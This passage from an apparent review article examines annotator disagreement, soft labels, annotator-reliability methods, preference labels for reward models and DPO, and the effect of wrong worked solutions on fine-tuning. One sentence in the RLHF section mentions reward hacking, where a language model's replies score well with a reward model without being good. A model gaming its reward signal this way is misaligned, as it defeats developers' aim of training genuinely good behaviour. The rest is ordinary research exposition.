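On some tasks, careful annotators disagree because they draw the line in different places, not because one of them is wrong. The HateXplain workers also marked the words that justified their labels. Among pairs of workers who split between "hateful" and "offensive", 58% marked sets of words that overlapped by more than half, and some marked exactly the same words. Muhumuza and colleagues take this as evidence against careless reading. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because an insult may be the obvious thing to mark in a short post, even for a careless reader.

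The same problem arises in political argument. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had people search 1,482 tweets about immigration and Covid-19 for enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. One tweet sarcastically contrasted refusing the vaccine with being free to travel. One annotator inferred the unstated conclusion that there was no real choice, while two saw no enthymeme.

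Agreement depended heavily on the annotators. Under the same guidelines, alpha was 0.69 and 0.75 on the two batches that one team of three labelled, and 0.22 and 0.28 on the two batches that another team labelled. Pastor and Oostdijk distinguish genuine differences of interpretation from inconsistencies caused by the difficulty of the work, which annotators found exhausting after two hours a day. Their data contain both kinds of disagreement.

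Collecting more labels does not necessarily settle such cases. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite earlier work on natural language inference in which raters still disagreed about what a sentence implies as researchers gathered more ratings.

### Training on soft labels

A soft label keeps the spread of answers. Suppose three of five annotators call a message abusive and two call it acceptable. The majority label is "abusive", the same as if all five had agreed. The soft label is 60% abusive and 40% acceptable. If *p* is the target probability of "abusive" and *q* the model's, training minimises the loss

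−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

| Model's probability of "abusive" | Loss with the majority label (p = 1) | Loss with the soft label (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 1.23 |

Raising the model's probability for the majority label from 60% to 95% lowers the loss when the training target is the majority label, but raises it when the target is the soft label. The soft-label loss is lowest at exactly 60%. Training on all five labels as separate examples has the same effect as training on the soft label, because the five losses add up to five times the soft-label loss.

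*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the distribution of annotators' votes estimates the true probabilities better than any single vote. The argument is sound where people really do differ, but five votes give a poor estimate of a population's views. If three of five annotators vote "abusive", the 95% interval for the share of all annotators who would do so runs from about 15% to 95%.

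If the message has one right answer, a soft label of 60% "abusive" is the wrong target. If the two classes are equally common and each annotator is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, three "abusive" votes and two "acceptable" votes make "abusive" 90% likely, because two votes on each side cancel out. The soft label therefore trains the model to be less confident than it should be.

A model picks the same label whether it gives that label a probability of 60% or 100%, so soft labels should change its confidence more than its accuracy. Most of the results fit this. On HateXplain, BERT scored 69.1% with both kinds of label, but soft labels lowered its average confidence in its mistakes at the hateful/offensive boundary from 71% to 65%. In the Arabic study, soft labels left F1 about the same, while bringing predictions closer to the annotators' answers on contested comments and moving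 them further away on unanimous ones. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) found the highest F1, 61.6, with hard labels, but soft labels better matched the spread of the annotators' answers. Its hard labels counted an emotion as present if any annotator chose it, so the result doesn't show how soft labels compare with majority voting.

The enthymeme study is more favourable to soft labels. DeBERTa reached an F1, averaged over the two classes, of 67.6 with soft labels and 64.7 with majority labels, and the share of enthymemes it found was 71% with soft labels and 61% with majority labels. But the test set had only 149 tweets, so the difference was about five more enthymemes found and two more false alarms. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, soft labels raised F1 by 1.8 points but slightly lowered the share of enthymemes found. The two models were also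 trained with different loss functions, and Pastor and Oostdijk say their results do not isolate the effect of keeping disagreement.

The crowd-label experiments offer another comparison, since keeping every worker's label is nearly the same as using soft labels. Keeping every label beat majority voting by 1.5 to 4.2 points on toxicity and film reviews. On the other two datasets, the methods differed by at most 0.3 points.

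### Models that represent each annotator

A soft label records how many people dissented but not who they were. Some models keep that information by predicting each person's label. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave each annotator a learned list of numbers, which the model adds to its representation of the text. This improved predictions of individual labels on six of eight datasets, including an emotion dataset where accuracy rose from about 63% to as much as 70%. Inserting the annotator's ID into the text instead made results worse. Part of the gain may come from learning which labels each person favours regardless of the text.

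Muhumuza and colleagues gave BERT a separate output for each of 106 HateXplain annotators and averaged the outputs to make a prediction. Accuracy rose to 82.6% on unanimous posts but fell to 54.5% on contested ones. The model was much less confident in its mistakes. This is a poor test of the approach because averaging discards most of what the model has learned about individual annotators, and scoring against the majority label gives no credit for predicting minority labels.

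Even when researchers score predictions against each annotator's own labels, the predictions are less accurate for annotators who disagree more with others. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, trained 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and measured how often each annotator differed from others on the same texts. For each additional standard deviation of disagreement, the squared prediction error rose by 0.025 of the squared rating range, or 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The number of labels an annotator had given made no significant difference.

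Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that such models favour people with popular opinions, and they advise dataset makers who want high performance to write guidelines that increase agreement. Their study is correlational, so it does not firmly support either point. Careless annotators, like people with unpopular opinions, disagree with others and are hard to predict. Stricter guidelines might make people more predictable by stopping them from giving their own opinions.

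### Learning whom to trust

REALM, the method that Ghiasvand and colleagues propose, also learns something about each annotator, but it treats disagreement as a sign of unreliability. For a task with *K* possible labels, it assumes that an annotator gives a label with probability

β × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − β) / K

Here β is the annotator's reliability, where 0 means random guessing and 1 means complete trust. Training adjusts β for every annotator along with the model's parameters, without gold labels.

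The formula reduces the influence of labels that look like guesses. Suppose there are three possible labels and the model gives an annotator's choice a probability of 5%. The choice then has 74% of its normal influence on the model if β is 0.95, and 4% if β is 0.2.

The table shows accuracy, averaged over three seeds, on four datasets with real annotators. The Dawid–Skene column uses labels merged with the error-rate procedure described earlier.

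| Dataset | All labels kept | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxicity | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

When each item had only one label, which rules out voting, REALM beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.8 to 7.7 points on the first three datasets. On the emotions dataset, where trained raters were about equally accurate, it made almost no difference. Ghiasvand and colleagues built each training pool from the most and least accurate annotators, which widens the differences in accuracy that REALM exploits, so the gains would probably be smaller with a typical crowd.

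REALM's largest gain, 50 points, comes from a more extreme simulation, a task with two options in which two of the three annotators choose the wrong option 90% of the time. About 63% of the labels are then wrong, so ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to choose the wrong option. Real annotators are rarely that consistently wrong.

### One right answer, or an answer that depends on who is asked

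REALM suits a task with one right answer, such as judging whether a film review is positive. It would be a poor choice for finding out whether a joke offends people. If a fifth of the annotators belong to the group that the joke targets and consistently object to it, REALM would tend to give them a low β and train the model on the other annotators' view.

Some contested questions have a right answer because an institution has chosen one. A platform that must apply the same rule to every user can define "hateful" in its policy. Annotators who depart from the policy are then making errors, so clearer guidelines and adjudication are appropriate. If the platform instead wants to know how a community will react, it has to decide whom to ask, and pressing those people to agree would remove the information it needs. After a pilot, Bazaid and Zubiaga made that choice explicitly by accepting only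 annotators who were citizens of the target country, had been born there and still lived there. Their labels describe the judgments of those annotators, who were all aged 20 to 31, and not those of Arabic speakers in general.

The test also has to match the purpose. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe a 2023 competition on detecting sexism in which six people labelled each tweet. The team that ranked first when the organisers scored predictions against single labels ranked 14th to 16th when they scored predictions against the spread of the six answers.

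## Preference labels, reward models and the models trained on them

There is rarely an authoritative standard for which of two chatbot replies is better, so annotators can legitimately disagree about preference labels even more often than about class labels. Preference labels also affect the final model less directly. In the experiments described so far, models mostly learned to give the same labels as the annotators. Developers collect preference labels to get a model that writes replies people will like, and the annotators' choices affect that model only through further training.

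### From a choice to a trained model

Most developers take two steps. First they train a reward model, which gives every reply a score, r. They usually assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. A wrong label therefore narrows the gap between two scores or reverses it.

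In the second step, the language model writes replies to many prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes replies with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. A penalty, whose strength is usually written β, keeps the language model close to its starting point. Without it, training tends to end in reward hacking, where the replies score well but are not good. Best-of-*n* sampling is a simpler way to use the scores, in which the language model writes *n* replies and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

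Rafailov and colleagues published a shortcut in 2023, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. They showed that the best possible outcome of the second step has a simple form. If π is the probability that the trained model gives a reply and π₀ the probability that the starting model gave it, then

r = β ln(π / π₀) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so a developer can put the first term into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on preference pairs, which is called DPO. If β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of one reply and halved that of the other, the implied gap between their scores is 0.5 × ln 2 + 0.5 × ln 2 = 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% chance that people prefer the first reply. DPO takes less compute than the two-step route, but a wrong label affects the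 final model directly, and the developer has no separate reward model to test first.

### How often people agree on the better reply

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected published estimates of how often preference labels differ from a reference judgement, such as an expert's. The estimates were 19% to 37% for crowdworkers, from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, and about 15% to 41% for language models and reward models acting as annotators. Two crowdworkers making independent errors at the rates Zheng and colleagues found would agree on 53% to 69% of pairs, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

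By the formula for random errors, a label with noise rate η is worth (1 − 2η)² of a correct one. This fraction is also the kappa between two equally accurate annotators when the order of the replies is random. At the crowdworkers' error rates, it lies between 0.07 and 0.38. If the disagreement consists of random errors, a kappa of 0.2 therefore means that a developer needs roughly five times as many preference labels as if every label were correct.

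Some disagreement among annotators reflects real differences in preference. If 60% of people prefer reply A, a 60–40 split among annotators is the correct signal, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts it to a small reward gap of 0.41. A reward model needs such splits to learn that two replies are nearly equal.

Machine checks of preference labels are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran a separate reward model over five open preference datasets. In four of them, it scored the preferred reply higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The reward model also makes mistakes, so the share of wrong labels could differ from the 20% to 30% of pairs where the two disagree. If the labels were 90% accurate, the reward model 80% accurate and their errors independent, the two would agree on 74% of pairs.

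### Filtering out disagreement

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are a well-documented case of developers raising low annotator agreement. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 annotators rate replies from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a weighted kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, was initially 0.465. The team then clarified the guidelines for awkward cases and removed annotators who kept disagreeing with the rest. When the first three ratings of a reply were far apart, two more people rated it, and the team kept the three closest ratings. Kappa rose to 0.706. Dropping the roughly 10% of samples on which the remaining ratings still differed by more than two points raised it to 0.791. The team and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations.

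Much of that rise could come from the selection. If five people choose between two options by flipping coins, at least three always match, so keeping the three closest answers produces perfect agreement from random answers. A five-point scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. The final kappa therefore can't be converted into an accuracy the way the kappa of two unselected annotators can.

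RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher score. Meta's Llama 3 70B reached 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 79.1% on Open Assistant, 73.9% on HH-RLHF and 66.1% on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per reply. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, their label formats and the models that wrote the replies. HelpSteer's replies came from a single older model and were a third as long as HelpSteer2's. The comparison doesn't include a reward model trained on the unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings, so the contribution of the filtering is unknown.

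Later releases asked annotators to compare two replies directly, on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) left out pairs with an average near zero, such as two slight votes for one reply and one slight vote for the other, because they might add noise. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) followed similar rules for the 40,476 pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They recruited people with relevant degrees for the science questions and people with software jobs for the code, and the weighted kappa after filtering was 0.89. Their reward models scored 82.4% on a harder benchmark, RM-Bench, about ten points above earlier reward models. Better annotators, new prompts and filtering were again introduced together, so the gain can't be credited to any one of them. Filtering out near-ties also removes the pairs from which a reward model could learn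 what a small difference in quality looks like.

The HelpSteer3 paper also argues that RewardBench is flawed. The right answers to its maths questions were formatted differently from the wrong ones, and OpenAI's GPT-4 picked some of the winning answers to its chat questions. HelpSteer2 probably gained little from the second flaw, because people made its labels, but a benchmark with such shortcuts is a poor basis for attributing a ten-point lead to label quality.

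### Better working conditions for the same annotators

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Skywork AI, reports a more controlled experiment. The researchers started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across their benchmarks. They had the same annotators check three different sets of preference pairs under three sets of conditions, and added each set of pairs to the training data.

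| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new pairs (starting reward model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two replies | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also information about the task and guidelines written for that pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and language model assistants, under a strict checking procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the annotators began, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of the three sets and found that the scores differed by at most 0.6 points. The 0.7-point benefit of the guidelines, measured between the first two conditions, is barely larger than the largest difference between the sets. The 2.1-point gap between the second and third conditions is much harder to explain by differences between the sets.

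The strict procedure required annotators to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code, although they made the final decision themselves. HelpSteer3's annotators could search the web but could not use language models. Language models may therefore have contributed some of the judgement behind the 3.2 points, but in a related comparison, pairs filtered by language models alone raised the score by only 0.1.

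The 3.2 points also include an indirect benefit. Elsewhere in the Skywork pipeline, language models labelled more pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples in their prompts. Liu and colleagues attribute 2.3 points to human checking and 0.9 to these examples. Good human labels can therefore improve a reward model both as training data and as examples for a cheaper annotator. However, the experiment varied working conditions, not label accuracy, so it does not measure the effect of one more point of accuracy.

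In an early version of the project, adding 12 million pairs from public datasets without checking or changing their labels did not improve on the starting reward model, whose training data came from a set of about 80,000 pairs. Random errors can't easily explain this, because even if 40% of the 12 million labels were wrong at random, they would be as useful as about 480,000 correct ones. The errors more likely followed a pattern, perhaps because language models had made many of the labels and tended to prefer the same kinds of responses. The pairs may also have had little to do with what the benchmarks test.

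Adding checked preference pairs steadily raised the benchmark score. With about 290,000 of them, a reward model with 8 billion parameters beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. Adding pairs from the 14 million that had been rejected, with winner and loser swapped, raised the final average from 85.8 to 88.6. Swapping helps only if the original labels were wrong more often than right, at least by the benchmarks' standards.

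### Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

Suppose that a reward model's score equals the true quality of a reply plus a random error, and that both follow bell curves. When a developer selects replies with high scores, part of the rise in score is real improvement and the rest is luck. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, related that share to the accuracy of the reward model. If *s* is the share that is real, their equations reduce to

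accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

| Reward model's accuracy | Share of the rise in score that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

Under these assumptions, a more accurate reward model always gives a better result, and the gain from 70% to 80% is large. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the standard of true quality while the other nine guided a language model, which gave 90 combinations.

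Reward model accuracy predicted the quality of the final model, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems too harsh for correlations of that size, though reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different final models. Under the bell-curve assumptions, true quality should keep rising as best-of-n sampling chooses from more replies, but with some combinations of reward models it fell. Those reward models probably had systematic errors, which choosing from more replies exploited. Wen and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning without the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point, so ordinary training might show a closer relationship.

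*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best language models. Small T5 models were trained to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness that were 44% to 77% accurate. This is weak evidence for a paradox. Reward models also scored the final answers, and these were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the most accurate ones being tested. The study also used a single dataset and varied accuracy by changing how long the reward models were trained, not by changing the labels.

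### What accuracy leaves out

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a better explanation. A reward model's accuracy depends only on which of two replies gets the higher score. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap, because it raises a reply's probability in proportion to how far its score is above the average. Suppose a language model writes two replies equally often. If their scores are 1 and 0, each is half a point from the average. If the scores are 0.01 and 0, the ranking is the same, but training raises the better reply's probability a hundred times more slowly.

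Razin and colleagues studied reward variance, the spread of a reward model's scores over the replies that the language model is likely to write. They proved that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the lower limit on training time rises tenfold. A language model can therefore improve more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a poor one, if the accurate model has lower reward variance.

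The researchers tested the idea on Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and used a strong reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own replies and replies from an existing dataset. For comparison, they also trained Pythia on the true scores and on a compressed version that kept the ranking but narrowed the gaps. The table shows five of the seven cases, with all scores on a common scale.

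| Source of the scores | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's own replies | Accuracy on the dataset's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on Pythia's replies | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half and half | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Reward model trained only on the dataset's replies | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True scores | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed scores improved Pythia more slowly than less accurate reward models did, and early in training some reward models worked better than the true scores. Across the seven cases, true improvement after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's replies. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94.

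The negative correlation depends a good deal on the two perfectly accurate cases, one of which the researchers built to have small gaps. Among the five trained reward models, accuracy on Pythia's own replies rose with variance, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A developer could equally conclude that accuracy matters but should be measured on replies from the model being trained. However, Wen and colleagues found that using such replies did not consistently improve their predictions.

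The argument is also mainly about training speed. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer, the benefit from the imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse. They say that accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking, and they prove that a perfectly accurate one is always the best choice for best-of-n sampling. Their result is a reason to check the spread of a reward model's scores as well as its accuracy, but not a reason to accept worse labels.

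Wrong labels in fact reduce the spread. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive the scores that a reward model learns when a share η of its labels is flipped at random. If *p* is the true chance that people prefer reply A, the learned chance is

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p)

If 99% of people prefer reply A in one pair and 70% do in another, the true score gaps are 4.6 and 0.85. With 20% random errors in the labels, the learned gaps shrink to 1.35 and 0.49, which are less than a third and a little over half of their true sizes. Rescaling the scores afterwards can't undo this, because the large gaps shrink proportionally more than the small ones. The ranking of the replies stays correct, so accuracy could look almost unchanged while the reward model gives much weaker guidance about which replies are clearly bad.

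### Wrong labels and the final model

Gao and colleagues tested how deliberately added label errors affect the final model. They fine-tuned T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, to summarise posts or answer users, then generated eight replies to each prompt and grouped them into four pairs. They used a larger reward model to choose the better reply in each pair and treated its choices as correct. They then corrupted 5% to 50% of those choices and trained T5 on them with DPO. Using the same reward model, they measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model beat the starting model. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

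Below 30% noise, raising the noise by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%, where the labels carried no information. The equivalent number of clean examples explains this pattern. The summarising task had roughly 370,000 pairs. By the formula, 10% noise reduces them to the equivalent of about 240,000 clean pairs, which is probably still plenty, but 40% noise leaves about 15,000 and 45% fewer than 4,000.

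Gao and colleagues found that three kinds of label error did similar harm, and concluded that the rate of noise matters but its type does not. However, all three kinds were random. One gave every pair the same chance of a wrong label, and the other two gave close pairs a higher chance, as would happen with human annotators. None consistently favoured, say, longer or more flattering replies, so the experiment did not test the effect of systematic errors.

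Wang, Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer models and real datasets. They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in a dialogue dataset and a summarising dataset, then trained Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (1.7 billion) on the data. GPT-5 judged the results. For the reward models, the win rate is how often the best of 20 replies beat the starting model's ordinary reply. The table shows averages across the two datasets and two models.

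| Training method | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ordinary loss | 76.0 | 71.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward model, corrected loss | 78.3 | 76.0 | 70.0 |
| DPO, ordinary loss | 76.7 | 69.7 | 59.7 |
| DPO, corrected loss | 86.3 | 85.0 | 76.8 |

With the ordinary loss, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the win rate by 4 to 7 points, and flipping another 20% lowered it by 10 more. The effect per wrong label is larger than this suggests, because the datasets already contained errors and some flips corrected them. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% at random would raise the noise rate only from 25% to 35%. The first ten-point drop in label accuracy would then lower the win rate by 4 to 7 points, and the next by about 10. These rates aren't comparable with the 0.17 to 0.37 points of accuracy per point in the classification experiment,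 because a win rate measures improvement over a starting model. It also depends on the judge, and experts and crowdworkers can pick opposite winners.

The corrected loss is the method that the paper proposes. If Δ is the score gap in favour of the reply marked as better, and η the assumed noise rate, then

loss = −ln[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)], where a = η / (1 − η)

Apart from a constant, this is the Bradley–Terry loss for an annotator who picks the wrong reply with probability η. It mainly affects labels that the model strongly contradicts. With the ordinary loss, a pair with a gap of −5 produces a gradient at 99% of the maximum strength. With the corrected loss and an assumed noise rate of 20%, this falls to about 2%, so one implausible label has little influence. REALM, which estimates each annotator's reliability, works in much the same way.

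Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the noise rate is safe as long as the estimate stays below 50%. This is useful because nobody knows the true rate, but the proof assumes that every pair has one reply that everyone should prefer. On questions of taste, the corrected loss would treat a consistent minority's choices as errors, so the model would learn less from them.

### Keeping the labels that look reliable

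Gao and colleagues also tried remedies. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model did not help in general, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, made things worse. Discarding low-confidence pairs helped with certain kinds of noise.

Djuhera and colleagues built a new dataset by filtering five existing ones. They kept pairs with well-written prompts, useful kinds of task, and labels that matched a reward model's ranking. The new dataset is 30% smaller than the best single dataset, but models trained on it scored higher on the main benchmarks. They found that filtering only by prompt quality or only by agreement with the reward model was not enough. This is good evidence that a smaller, better-chosen dataset can produce better models than a larger one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing wrong labels.

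Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested a way to spend less on human labels. They trained a very small language model, with 125 million or 500 million parameters, on 30% of a dataset's human preference labels and had it label the rest. They then weighted each new label in DPO by the small model's confidence, from 0 for a tie to 1 for certainty. Averaged over four datasets, this gave win rates of 68.8% for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 70.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 66.4% and 65.1% from training on all of the human labels.

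The finding is surprising because the small models agreed with the human labels on only about 65% of pairs. One possible explanation is that confident labels contain fewer errors. Weighting by confidence also beat keeping only the most confident 30% of labels, averaging 72.3% compared with 68.5%.

Several features of the experiment weaken the comparison. Each figure comes from a single run, and more than half of the larger model's average gain comes from one dataset, on which it gained 12.3 points. Reward models judged the replies, so a final model could score well by matching their biases. The baselines also differed, because before DPO each model learned to imitate the replies marked as better, and the small model chose those replies in one condition while people chose them in the other. Since the win rate measures improvement over the baseline, a worse baseline in the small-model condition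 would make that model's labels look better than they were.

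## Written answers and worked solutions as training data

Developers usually train a model to imitate written answers before they train it on preferences. Each answer is a whole text, such as a reply to a customer or a worked solution to a maths problem, and can be good in one respect and bad in another. A reply to a bank customer might give the right delivery time for a new card but not explain what to do if the card never arrives.

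### Four kinds of quality

An answer is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it covers what the person needed. Style includes tone, length and layout. Variety is a property of the whole dataset. A thousand near-copies of one excellent answer would each be rated highly, but a model would learn little from most of them.

Experts usually give the most trusted scores for correctness. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025), a study of wrong training data, three experts sorted answers about code, finance, health and law into correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.86, which is high but covers only correctness. For other qualities, developers often write a rubric, which lists criteria to score separately, as was done in HelpSteer. A language model can apply a rubric to thousands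 of answers at little cost.

A single agreement figure for overall quality is hard to interpret. Two graders may both give a reply four out of five for different reasons, one because of a wrong fact and the other because of a cold tone. Two graders who give different scores may still agree on every fact and differ only in taste. The figure therefore does not show how many answers are wrong. Graders also cannot judge variety across answers by reading one answer at a time.

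Automatic scoring also produces errors. According to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), rule-based checkers can reject a right answer written in another form, and superficial cues can sway language models that act as judges. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a test for such judges, in which researchers corrupted either the steps or the final answer in 720 worked solutions. A judge that accepts broken steps followed by a right answer is probably checking only the answer, a problem that earlier work cited in the paper also found.

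### Small curated sets and automatic filters

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People rated its replies as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. *AlpaGasus* (2023) automated the selection by having ChatGPT score the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset and keeping about 9,000 of the best. GPT-4 judged a model trained on those examples to be better than one trained on the full set.

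Such filters did much less well when later researchers compared them with random selection. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested several methods for choosing 10,000 examples from a large, varied pool. None consistently beat random selection by more than one point, and most scored within the range of five random draws. No method was significantly better than random, but if each had only one run per benchmark, the test could not have found a significant difference, because a single result would beat all five random draws by chance one time in six. *Chasing Random* (2024) found that the ranking of selection methods changed with the dataset, the number of examples and the benchmark, and that some methods could do worse than random.

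Selection works better when the developer knows what the model is for. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) chose 10,000 training examples for one task at a time, from a pool of either 200,000 or 5.8 million. Several methods did worse with the larger pool. The best method, RDS, looks for examples that a model represents similarly to examples of the target task. It came first on every task but one when it chose from the larger pool.

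Whether 1,000 examples are enough also depends on what the model is supposed to learn, and LIMA's result is better evidence about style than about skill. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which the formatting and style of a model's answers stopped improving after about 100 examples, while its reasoning kept improving with more. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), about 16,000 worked solutions raised a model's average score on maths and coding tests from 54.2 to 69.4, and more solutions raised it further. In *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), scores rose steadily as the number of examples grew from 316 to 31,600, and the paper's dataset outperformed two hand-curated sets of about 1,000 solutions.

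### Solutions with wrong answers and wrong steps

A worked solution's final answer can be right when its reasoning is bad, or wrong when most of its steps are sound. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, read ten solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers by Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. Six of the solutions with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed. One flawed solution to a counting problem counted some combinations twice but still reached the right total of 9. Developers who keep only solutions with right answers therefore keep some bad reasoning and discard some that is mostly sound.

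Li and colleagues tested which flaws matter. They took 4,618 correct solutions written by QwQ, an Alibaba reasoning model, altered them in several ways, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) on each version. For the wrong-answer version, they instead used 4,618 QwQ solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The table shows average accuracy on four maths tests.

| Training solutions | Average accuracy |
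|---|---|
| None (model before fine-tuning) | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of the digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, only the final explanation kept | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

The solutions with wrong answers lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, a third of what the model gained from correct ones. Most of that drop comes from one 30-problem test, on which the model solved nine problems instead of twelve, so the true drop could easily be smaller or larger.

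Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters much more than its content. The digit results have another possible explanation, which is how random errors are distributed. If 70% of the digits are replaced with random ones, the right digit still appears 30% + 7% = 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7% of the time, so the right digit is still the best guess. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the model learns to write nonsense. Shuffling all the steps also leaves no correct pattern to learn, because no example shows what should come first. More than 92% of the answers from models trained on shuffled steps began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", even though there was no earlier step to reconsider.

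Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. A small Qwen model attempted 3,000 maths problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 solutions with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Across several models, training only on the solutions with wrong answers gave 97.7% of the accuracy and 94.7% of the improvement that came from training on those with right answers. On tests of science, coding and general reasoning, models trained on the two sets scored about one point apart.

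Models trained on wrong solutions even became better at the problems in the training set. The accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on those problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on correct solutions. If the model had memorised the wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen. The 16 attempts at a problem probably went wrong in different ways, so training did not reinforce any single wrong answer. The set of wrong solutions is also 16% larger than the correct set and contains more attempts at hard problems, and both differences could hide some of the harm.

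Yu and colleagues argue that worked solutions mainly teach models how to approach problems, such as by breaking them into parts. To test this, they trained each of two models only on problems it could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. The models improved nearly as much as models trained on 3,000 random problems.

Wrong solutions do much more harm when nothing in them is sound. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma 2 write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, mixed them with correct solutions, and fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on each mixture.

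| Training solutions | Accuracy on 500 maths problems |
|---|---|
| None (model before fine-tuning) | 12% |
| Written by people, all correct | 17% |
| Written by Gemma 2, right answers | 23% |
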